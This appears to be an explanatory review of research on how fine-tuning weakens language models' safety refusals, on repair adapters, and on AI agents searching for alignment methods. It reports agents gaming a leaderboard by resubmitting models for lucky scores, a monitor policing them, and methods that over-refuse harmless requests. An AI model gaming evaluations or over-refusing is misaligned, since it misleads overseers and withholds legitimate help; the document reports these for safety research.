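A model fine-tuned from an open-weight assistant starts with its parent's weights, and so with its parent's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning can weaken this tendency even when the new training data are harmless. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on versions of Alpaca and Dolly, two general-purpose instruction datasets, that contained no safety-related questions. Both models then gave more harmful answers. Deliberately harmful data did more damage, but a developer who trains on ordinary instructions has no warning that the model may become less safe.

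Later audits found the same loss in many other models, but found others that lost nothing or became safer. Some of this variation is real, and some comes from how researchers measure safety.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

One explanation is that the model forgets part of its safety training as it learns new material. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), at Canada's National Research Council, tested this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on its own answers. This made it only slightly more harmful than before, and far less harmful than training it on the original answers did. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from unfamiliar content or style in the answers, and much less from the training process. König and colleagues' control students, which learned from an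 intact copy of themselves, also lost little safety.

The size of the change to the weights does not explain the loss either. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmless instructions. After one run, a judge model flagged 14.1 percentage points more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmful requests. Random changes of the same size to the same weights moved the flagged share by only 0.3 points.

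Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, which is that refusals are more fragile when the parent's original safety data resembles the later training data. They built several assistants from the Llama 2 7B base model, each with a different selection of safety examples, and fine-tuned them on Alpaca. After fine-tuning, the harmfulness score was 44.7% for the assistant trained on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to Alpaca, compared with 39.7% for the one trained on the 5,000 least similar. The gap grew to 10.3 points when the researchers also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data, as Bianchi and colleagues had done.

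Similarity is probably a secondary factor, however. Using all of the roughly 7,700 safety examples lowered the score to 32.3%, which improved it more than choosing dissimilar ones did. With 1,000 examples, a random selection did worse (56.3%) than the most similar ones (48.3%), which the theory does not predict.

Other researchers have looked for where in a model safety is stored. If refusals depended on a distinct part of the weights, developers could protect that part during fine-tuning or restore it afterwards. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* tested whether such a part exists and concluded that it does not. A repair may still work if some layers matter more for safety than others, but it would likely affect other abilities too.

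### What audits of descendants found

The broadest audit, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. It compares fine-tuned models with their parents on general safety tests and tests specific to each field. The changes were large, and many models improved on some tests but got worse on others. Khan and colleagues conclude that evaluating the parent's safety is not enough to manage the risks of a descendant.

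In smaller studies, medical training often weakened a model's safety, but not always. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by training Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on a medical exam hardly changed (52.5% to 50.6%), so a developer who checked only the exam would have missed the loss. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medical version of Qwen3 8B did worse than its parent on every safety-related measure, including measures of demographic bias and of how the model handled contradictions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their parents, but that the UltraMedical models were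 consistently safer.

Fine-tuning on customer service data can weaken a chat model's safety. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports training several chat models on 5,000 pairs of real messages about bookings. The average share of strong refusals on SORRY-Bench fell from 42.6% to single digits. Safety declined most when the messages still contained personal information.

### The same training with a different random seed

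Fine-tuning is partly random because details such as the order of the training examples depend on a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Fraser and colleagues measured how much the seed matters by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on Alpaca, five times each with different seeds. They saved a copy of each model after every pass through the data. Including those from models trained on their own answers, they had 150 copies to test on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

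Every combination of model and dataset became substantially more harmful than its parent, though the size of the increase was less certain. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests between models that a developer would describe identically. Some of the difference may come from chance in how the models generate answers. When the researchers put one request to the same model twice, it rebuked the user the first time and wrote racist remarks the second time.

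Researchers who train each model only once could therefore mistake a lucky seed for a successful repair. If a new method lowered the compliance rate from 82% to 73%, the gain would be no larger than the difference between two seeds in this experiment. Fraser and colleagues recommend doing several runs of one model rather than single runs of many models.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, through OpenAI's own service, and it became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after fine-tuning. Open models that users download and fine-tune themselves don't automatically get such measures.

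### Training in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) extended the question to other languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They wrote 1,000 harmless training examples with the help of a Gemini model and translated them into eight languages, including Hindi, Irish and Portuguese. They then used this data to fine-tune six small assistants from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, varying the seeds and settings, which gave them 357 models including the six originals. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of the training data.

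The largest highlighted effect was in Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training in that language. On the English test, the version trained in English hardly changed, and most versions trained in other languages complied less often than the original model. A developer who tested only in English could therefore conclude that fine-tuning had made the model safer. However, most models initially complied less often in other languages than in English, and a model whose compliance rate quadruples from a low level can still refuse most harmful requests.

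The effect of fine-tuning varied with model size and family. Compliance with harmful requests often doubled in the smaller Gemma (1 billion parameters), and it rose on the English test for both Llama models whatever the training language. The smallest Qwen complied less often after training in almost every language, but it also complied less often with harmless requests, so the training may have damaged it. In two-thirds of cases, compliance rose more when a model was trained and tested in the same non-English language than when it was trained and tested in English.

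### Broken answers that count as unsafe

The change in a safety score after fine-tuning can also reflect a loss of ability. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), from the same Canadian institute, trained four assistants on tasks with answers that a program can check. For each task, they picked the version with the highest accuracy, as a developer would. This table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard, Meta's judge model, labelled unsafe:

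| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School maths, worked solutions | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions, with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Science questions, one-letter answers | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Reading questions, true or false | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

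The two highest figures come from models trained on one-letter answers. These models could also respond to a harmful request with a single letter, which is harmless, but Llama Guard labelled many of these responses unsafe, probably because its training data contained nothing like them. Much of the apparent loss of safety in the two Qwen models may therefore be a reduced ability to write normal answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers as well as their safety.

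This objection does not apply to most of the other rows, where the changes are small or favourable. Qwen3 4B, which started out the least safe, became much safer after training on maths. Longer training also tended to undo an early rise in harmfulness, whereas Fraser and colleagues had found that harmfulness stayed high or kept rising. The two studies used different models and settings, so it is unclear when more training helps.

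### Benchmarks and judges that disagree

Even when a model's answers are coherent, whether it seems to have become safer can depend on the test. After training on school maths, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers than its parent on SORRY-Bench but more on 500 clearly harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection. The training and the judge were the same in both cases.

The results also depend on how safety is defined. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, while SORRY-Bench's judge model checks whether a response complies with the request. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes through the data, while compliance rose overall. Both can be true if the model attempts more requests but writes less dangerous answers.

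Judging answers in other languages adds another source of error. Hawkins and colleagues translated answers back into English before a judge model labelled them. They expected translation errors to matter little, because a rough translation usually shows whether a model complied. Nikkumbh and colleagues checked a similar assumption by comparing a judge model that reads Korean with human readers of Korean.

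Fine-tuning Tiny Aya on harmless English, Korean and Chinese instructions raised the share of its Korean answers that the judge flagged from 5.2% to 17.9%, averaged over three seeds. The share of English answers flagged did not detectably change. Removing all the Korean training examples made almost no difference, so fine-tuning can damage a model's safety in a language that is absent from the fine-tuning data.

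Four people read Korean answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. One, a researcher on the team, found no clear increase in unsafe answers. The other three, native speakers from outside the team, estimated increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, all below the judge model's 14.1 points on the same run. The judge also flagged answers to harmless prompts 5.5 points more often after fine-tuning. If this is because it is generally more likely to flag the new writing style, subtracting those 5.5 points would reduce the average rise on harmful requests from 12.7 to 7.2 points.

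The loss is therefore real, but smaller than the judge's results indicated. The fourfold increase in Portuguese could also be too high for similar reasons, but the same correction cannot be applied to it because it comes from a different judge and different models. General damage to the model does not explain the whole effect either. When the researchers trained Tiny Aya to summarize news, its summaries improved, but the flagged share of its Korean answers still rose by 4.5 points.

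### Repairing one model at a time

The most direct remedy is to add safety examples to the new training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues took 47 of Tiny Aya's own refusals and mixed five copies of each into the harmless instructions. This preserved more safety in Korean than SafeGrad, a method that adjusts each training step to avoid conflict with safety. It also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

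Other methods edit the weights after training, and their results depend heavily on the strength of the edit. In the clinical assistant described in *SafeTune*, a carefully scaled edit raised the refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0% and left the medical score at 50.0%. In another run, the same kind of edit at full strength did far more harm than the original fine-tuning, cutting the refusal rate to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%.

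Developers have to do all of this for every descendant, and they may retrain a model each time they collect new data. With a reusable part, they could do much of the work once for a whole family of models. *NeST* (2026) reports an early success with this approach. Researchers found groups of safety-related neurons in each parent and used them to repair ten descendants. Fine-tuning had raised the average attack success rate from 44.5% to 53.8%, and the repair lowered it to 0.8%. Refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones could also produce a rate that low, so the repaired models need to be tested for over-refusal.

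### SafeGene: one adapter for a family

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) developed a reusable safety adapter in *SafeGene*. They weaken the refusals of a copy of a safe assistant, then train a LoRA adapter on the copy to restore the original's behaviour. The training includes harmless prompts so that the adapter does not simply learn to refuse.

Next, they decide which layers of the adapter to keep. For each layer $\ell$, they measure the average size of the model's internal activity on harmful prompts, $\mu_h$, and on harmless ones, $\mu_b$, and compute a score:

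$$
c_\ell = \max(\mu_h - \gamma\,\mu_b,\ 0)
$$

$\gamma$ sets how heavily activity on harmless prompts counts against a layer. With $\gamma = 1$, a layer that averages 12 on harmful prompts and 10 on harmless ones scores 2, and a layer that averages 11 and 11.5 scores 0. The method keeps the layers with the highest scores, since these respond most selectively to harmful prompts. The developer does this once per model family.

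The finished adapter then adds a correction to a descendant's own weights in each selected layer. The correction to layer $\ell$ is $\alpha_\ell B_\ell A_\ell$, where $B_\ell$ and $A_\ell$ are the frozen adapter matrices and $\alpha_\ell$ is a single number that starts at 1. Training changes only the $\alpha_\ell$ values, using a few safety examples suited to the descendant. Training a new adapter would typically change tens of thousands of numbers in each layer.

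The recalibration loss rewards safe answers to harmful prompts and normal answers to harmless ones. It also includes two penalties:

$$
\lambda_1\sum_\ell(\alpha_\ell-1)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_\ell|\alpha_\ell|
$$

The first penalty keeps each layer near its original strength, and the second shrinks layers that contribute little. If the examples give no reason to prefer any particular strength for a layer, the two penalties balance at $\alpha_\ell = 1 - \lambda_2/(2\lambda_1)$, which is 0.9 when $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.2$. A layer that interferes with harmless answers would end up with a lower value.

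### How well the adapter worked

The researchers tested five assistants with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one separately on four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. This gave 20 descendants. The table shows average attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests, with separate rows for three of the five assistants:

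| Assistant | Original | Fine-tuned | With SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% |
| Average of all five | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% |

After repair with SafeGene, the models complied with an average of 28.44% of harmful requests, down 11.48 points and below the rate of the original assistants. The reduction ranged from 4.4 points for Llama to 21.5 points for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

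Average accuracy on the four tasks was 90.12% with the adapter and 90.06% without it. Accuracy fell in 13 of the 20 descendants, and the average would have fallen by about a quarter of a point without a 5.9-point rise for GLM-4 on news topics. That loss would still be small, but classification accuracy does not measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

The choice of tasks also leaves the study open to the Canadian objection. All four tasks have very short answers, and one is the set of yes-or-no questions that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used. If some descendants replied to harmful requests with a bare label, the judge model may have misread those replies, and part of the measured loss and repair of safety would be a loss and repair of coherence. Wang, Kou and colleagues checked some answers from one assistant with a second judge, but both judges could misread an incoherent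 answer in the same way. A test on descendants that write full answers would show whether the measured changes were in safety or coherence.

### A patch for models already on the web

Han and Takahashi (2026), at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, tested their *Safety Direction Adapter* on models that other people had fine-tuned and published. This is closer to the position of a company that downloads a model without knowing exactly how its maker trained it. The main study covers eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B and four related to Qwen3 1.7B. The researchers favoured models with good documentation and included some that their makers had deliberately made less safe, so the sample is not random.

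The patch needs no training. The researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the official assistant and take the difference between its average internal activity on the two groups, which gives a direction associated with safety. They turn this direction into an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, which users can attach to any model with the same parent and later remove. Unlike SafeGene, which adjusts its strength for each descendant, this patch is made once and reused.

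Han and Takahashi scored each model on safety, help with cyberattacks, over-refusal and general ability. The eight Llama models averaged 4.9 points lower on safety than the official assistant. This average includes the pretrained base model, which never had the assistant's safety training and scored 17.5 points lower. The other seven averaged 3.1 points lower. One descendant scored 6.2 points higher. Another, whose maker had tried to remove its refusals, scored only 1.9 points lower, so the safety score may not be very sensitive to refusals.

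The patch raised the Llama models' safety scores by about 8.5 points, more than they had lost, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. Averaged over all four scores, it closed about 55% of the gap to the official assistant. The Qwen models had not lost safety on average, and their main problem was over-refusal, so a patch that adds caution suited them poorly. It made them safer than the official assistant, but with a sharper trade-off between safety and both over-refusal and general ability.

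These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the test prompts came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to find the direction. The researchers found the direction with 60% of each benchmark's prompts and tested it on the remaining 40%. Han and Takahashi also do not claim that the patch withstands attackers who know about it or can change the weights.

Neither SafeGene nor the Safety Direction Adapter has been shown to transfer between incompatible architectures. Both correct particular weights, and an adapter made for layers of one width does not fit layers of another. Models of the same brand can therefore belong to different families, and Wang, Kou and colleagues had to make separate adapters for the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5.

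## Methods found on small models and re-run on larger ones

A training method is more portable than a safety adapter because the same program can train many different models. If methods that work on small models also work on large ones, researchers can search for methods on small models, where an experiment takes half an hour, and try only the best ones on large models.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The selected methods still helped when the researchers re-ran them on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. A few months earlier, Anthropic had taken a method found on a small open model, tried it on one of its production models,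 and seen no clear gain.

### How the agents searched

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result and the code for the others to build on. Most searches tried 150 to 220 methods.

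The monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, rejected any method that trained on text from the agent or from a model larger than the target. This ban makes the results easier to interpret than those of STAR-1 or the safety-tuned LLaMAs, where part of the gain may have come from imitating a safer teacher. Here, 74% of the methods used text written by the small model. Zhang's 8-billion-parameter Llama had done badly when trained on its own text, but 63% of these methods also replayed ordinary instruction data or penalized drift from the original model.

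The monitor also banned all benchmark data. The agents had the names of the three to five benchmarks they had to improve on, but not the test questions. For each failure, one more benchmark, hidden from the agents entirely, tested the same kind of failure on new material. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the data it processes, the hidden benchmark moved the attacks to a setting where the model uses tools.

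Some agents still tried to cheat. A later check of all 1,601 methods flagged 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Scores vary enough between runs for this to work occasionally, and one such method reached the top three on its leaderboard. The researchers selected none of the 39.

### The closed fraction

To compare benchmarks with different starting scores, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

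$$
\text{closed}(b) = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}
$$

Here $s_b$ is the trained model's score on benchmark $b$, $s_b^0$ is the original model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. A method that raises a score from 0.40 to 0.70 closes 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 of the gap, while one that raises a score from 0.80 to 0.84 closes 0.04/0.20 = 0.20 of the gap.

The agents' target was the geometric mean of these fractions. For the two benchmarks in the example, it is $\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.20}$, or about 0.32, compared with an ordinary average of 0.35. If the second score had stayed at 0.80, the ordinary average would still be 0.25, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving on the easy benchmarks while making no progress on a hard one.

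A method also had to pass a capability check of 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit. A method failed if the trained model's 95% interval on any of the three was entirely below the original model's.

### What the searches found

The table lists the ten failures, with scores from the first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Gap closed" is the geometric mean for the best method on the small model. The last two columns show the larger model on which the researchers later re-ran a method.

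| Failure | Small model | Gap closed | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | Qwen3.5 2B | 96% | Qwen3.5 4B | 2.0 |
| Deception | Gemma 2 2B | 82% | Gemma 2 9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5 2B | 79% | Qwen3.5 4B | 2.0 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 67% | Olmo 3 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | Olmo 3 7B | 60% | Phi-4 14B | 2.0 |
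| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 57% | Phi-4 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | Phi-4 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination (claims that a source does not support) | Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 3 7B | 39% | Phi-4 14B | 2.0 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5 2B | 26% | Qwen3.5 4B | 2.0 |

These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy scores. The researchers also chose the small model with the most room to improve for each failure. The hidden benchmarks are a better test, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on all ten.

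The deception method, for example, records a model's answers to plain questions and trains it to give the same answers under pressure. Gemma 2 2B may correctly say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but give a different answer when a user offers a tip for a more welcome one. Some training prompts contain a false statement, and others contain a true one in the same wording, so the model has to learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. Other examples reward it for following harmless formatting instructions. The whole set has 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

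The best deception method proposed by a human expert used the same idea. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method scored higher on all seven, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results.

For sycophancy, the researchers also tested whether the gain came from the training data or the training objective. When they allowed only supervised fine-tuning, the agents closed at most 4.5% of the gap with data of their own design and 6.0% with public data. Adding self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%. The unrestricted search reached 26.4% with a method that first adjusts the copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic. Each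 condition was run only once, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones suggest that reusing only the data from such a method would lose most of the benefit.

### Moving the methods to larger models

For each failure, the researchers picked the leading method that scored best on the hidden benchmark and ran it on one larger model. The larger model was trained from its own starting weights, with none transferred from the small model, much as Bianchi and colleagues had trained LLaMA and Falcon separately on the same data. The deception method builds its examples from the answers of the model it trains, so Gemma 2 9B presumably learned from its own answers rather than the 2B model's.

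The methods improved the larger models' scores on the hidden benchmarks for all ten failures. The researchers also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented scenarios to draw out bad behaviour over one, three or five turns and rated the worst behaviour in each conversation. The trained larger models never did worse than the originals and almost always did better. These audits are a better test than the hidden benchmarks, which the researchers had already used to choose the methods.

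In four of the ten pairs, the larger model also came from a different developer. For example, the power-seeking method was found on Meta's Llama and re-run on Microsoft's Phi. These methods therefore do not depend entirely on the details of one model family.

The researchers tried each method on only one larger model, and none of those models had more than 14 billion parameters. The Arabic preference pairs had made one model more cautious and another less cautious, so success on one new model does not guarantee success on the next. Ten successes in ten attempts are encouraging, but if a quarter of such methods failed on a new model, ten successes in a row would still happen about 6% of the time.

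Chen and colleagues chart the larger models' results but do not calculate how much of the gap the methods closed at that size. The methods clearly helped the larger models, but without that figure it is less clear whether they helped them as much as they helped the small ones. The published capability scores cover only the small models, so any side effects on the larger ones are unknown.

### The cost in following instructions

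On the small models, general knowledge scores stayed level or rose with eight of the ten selected methods, and school maths scores did so with seven. The largest drops in maths were 10 points with the reward-hacking method and 5 points with the social-bias method.

Instruction-following got worse with every method. IFEval scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination, and by smaller amounts for the other five failures. A loss of 10 points means that about one more prompt in ten gets an answer that breaks an instruction, which users would probably notice.

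All ten methods passed the capability check because it has a wide tolerance. A score of 70% on 200 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about ±6.4 points, so two such intervals overlap unless the scores are nearly 13 points apart. Chen and colleagues put the tolerance at roughly 11 to 13 points and acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse in capability.

None of these losses is statistically significant on its own, but all ten methods lowered the score. If each method were equally likely to raise or lower it, that would happen about once in a thousand times. The true probability is somewhat higher because several methods started from the same model and share its baseline score, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation. The first version of the paper described the methods as preserving general capability, and the revised abstract says "largely preserving".

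### Tuning to a single benchmark

Requiring methods to improve on several benchmarks at once seems to have been important. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimize for only one prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other benchmarks from the main search, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

A chart in the first version shows that this narrow method also closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark for prompt injection. Someone checking only InjecAgent would have concluded that the method worked in general. One hidden benchmark per failure is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, although the methods in the main search also had to improve on several other benchmarks.

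The researchers repeated the experiment for jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on three others was at most 0.03 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing indiscriminately. On HarmBench, methods that the researchers rejected for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the ones they accepted.

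Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. The researchers audited four methods for reducing deception, taken from different points on the leaderboard, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the bottom of the leaderboard worsened this to 8.1, although it had slightly raised the benchmark score. A method from the middle scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. Improvements in benchmark score beyond the middle of the leaderboard may therefore have added little safety, so a developer choosing a method to re-run on a large model could reasonably prefer a simple one from the upper half to a complicated winner.

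### Searching on the large model itself

Chen and colleagues searched for methods directly on two large models, GLM-4 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B, rather than moving them from smaller ones. They used Petri to score ten kinds of harm together. For each model, twelve agents with eight processors each worked for a week, or about 16,000 processor-hours. By comparison, training all 1,601 methods in the small-model searches would have taken about 800 hours, not counting evaluation.

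The score was the share of harms that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the gaps closed on those harms. A method that closed 40% of the gap on five of the ten harms would score 20%, the same as one that closed 20% on all ten. The best acceptable methods scored 21.6% on the 32B model and 38.7% on the 72B model.

Over-refusal was the main obstacle. Of the 73 versions of the 32B model that the researchers rejected, 69 refused harmless requests more often than the original. One of these scored 48.0%, more than twice the score of the best acceptable version. In these runs, the researchers tested directly for over-refusal, which the three capability tests in the main study do not measure.

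In another direct search, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some initial supervised training but not most of Anthropic's safety training. The agents could change only the training data. They tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%.

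This result doesn't show whether methods transfer between models, because the agents searched on the same model that the researchers tested. It also probably overstates how well the agents did, because they had used the audit scores to choose their data. Anthropic's full training has to address many problems that the audit does not cover.

The researchers also did not test whether any of these gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a normal part of building a production model. In Olmo 3, that stage made some versions refuse harmful requests more often and others less often. A method that works on a finished assistant may need to be applied late in training, or repeated, to have the same effect in a full production process.

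The approach also requires a reliable way to measure the failure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating alignment research could lead people to believe that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Chen and colleagues studied only failures that already had benchmarks, partly for this reason.

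### The April 2026 study and a production model

An earlier Anthropic project also used agents to search for training methods, but for a different problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Both were Qwen models, the weaker with 0.5 billion parameters and the stronger with 4 billion.

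They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}
$$

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the student has closed 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the result is 0.75.

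The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The researchers then applied the two leading methods to the new tasks of judging whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where its score was about double the human result. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at judging code. This method relied heavily on the guesses the student made before training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

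A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, was less successful, with a gain of half a point, which is within the noise. According to Anthropic's summary, this trial used the agents' most effective method, but in the technical report Wen and colleagues identify it as a different method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore does not show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked.

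The method that failed corrects the weak teacher's labels by combining them with the strong model's own opinion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time, but the strong model gives reply B a 90% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

$$
\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.21
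$$

so the method changes the label to B. If the strong model gives B only a 52% chance, the probability for A is about 0.68, and the teacher's label stands.

In the production trial, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for these preferences too simply, by making the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. If so, the method might work on Sonnet 4 with better questions. The failure still shows that a method can depend on a property of the small model that nobody thought to check in the large one.

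The August study let agents test their methods on several datasets during the search, as recommended in April. This may partly explain why its methods transferred better. But the transfer test was also easier, because the methods were moved between openly available assistants of fairly similar size and never to a production model.

Searches on small models can also miss good methods. Wen and colleagues found that approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed in their search because the models were not capable enough, and they think some of these might work on larger models. Re-running only the most successful methods on a large model does not test those the agents abandoned during the search.

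## Predicting one model's safety from measurements on others

A developer who re-runs a training method on a larger model, or downloads a fine-tuned one, still has to find out how safe that model is. A full test can take thousands of prompts, which is too much work to repeat for every model. If results from already tested models could predict a new model's safety, a handful of prompts might be enough to test it.

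Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried to predict a model's safety from its size, family and reasoning ability, and from how similar its answers or internal activity are to those of other models. The most accurate predictions also used some direct tests of the model.

### A map built from models' answers

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected answers from 82 models by 24 providers, from the small open Llama 3.2 1B to closed models such as GPT-4o. They used 2,622 prompts in 11 harmful categories and one harmless category. They then placed models that give similar answers close together on a map.

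An embedding model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between models A and B depends on how far apart their lists are on each prompt:

$$
D(A,B) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert \mu_{A,j}-\mu_{B,j}\rVert^2}
$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts and $\mu_{A,j}$ is the list for model A's answer to prompt $j$, averaged if the model answers more than once. A standard technique then places every model in eight-dimensional space, preserving these distances as well as possible. Finally, Helm and colleagues predict a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of its neighbours. In one test, they averaged the rates of the five nearest.

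This invented example has three models, two prompts and lists of only two numbers:

| Model | Answer to prompt 1 | Answer to prompt 2 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | 20% |
| B | (1, 5) | (0, 6) | 60% |
| C | (4, 1) | (3, 2) | Unknown |

On both prompts, C's list differs from A's by (0, 1), which has a squared length of 1, so the distance between C and A is 1. C's list differs from B's by (3, −4) on both prompts, which has a squared length of 25, so the distance between C and B is 5. Model A is C's nearest neighbour, so the prediction for C is 20%.

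The prompts used to place C also give a rough direct measurement of its safety, so Helm and colleagues blended the two estimates, with weights learned from the models they already knew. With 50 prompts, the direct measurement's average weight was 84%. If C complied with 15 of 50 prompts, or 30%, the blended prediction would be 0.84 × 30% + 0.16 × 20% = 28.4%. With a single prompt, the direct measurement's weight was only 17%.

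Maps built from harmless prompts predicted attack success rates about as well as maps built from a typical harmful category. The general style of a model's answers therefore helps predict its safety, perhaps because models with similar styles often have similar training data.

### Finding the most susceptible quarter

Helm and colleagues tested the predictions on the 79 models with complete answers. They repeatedly treated 50 models as known and 29 as new, then tried to identify the new models whose attack success rates were in the highest quarter.

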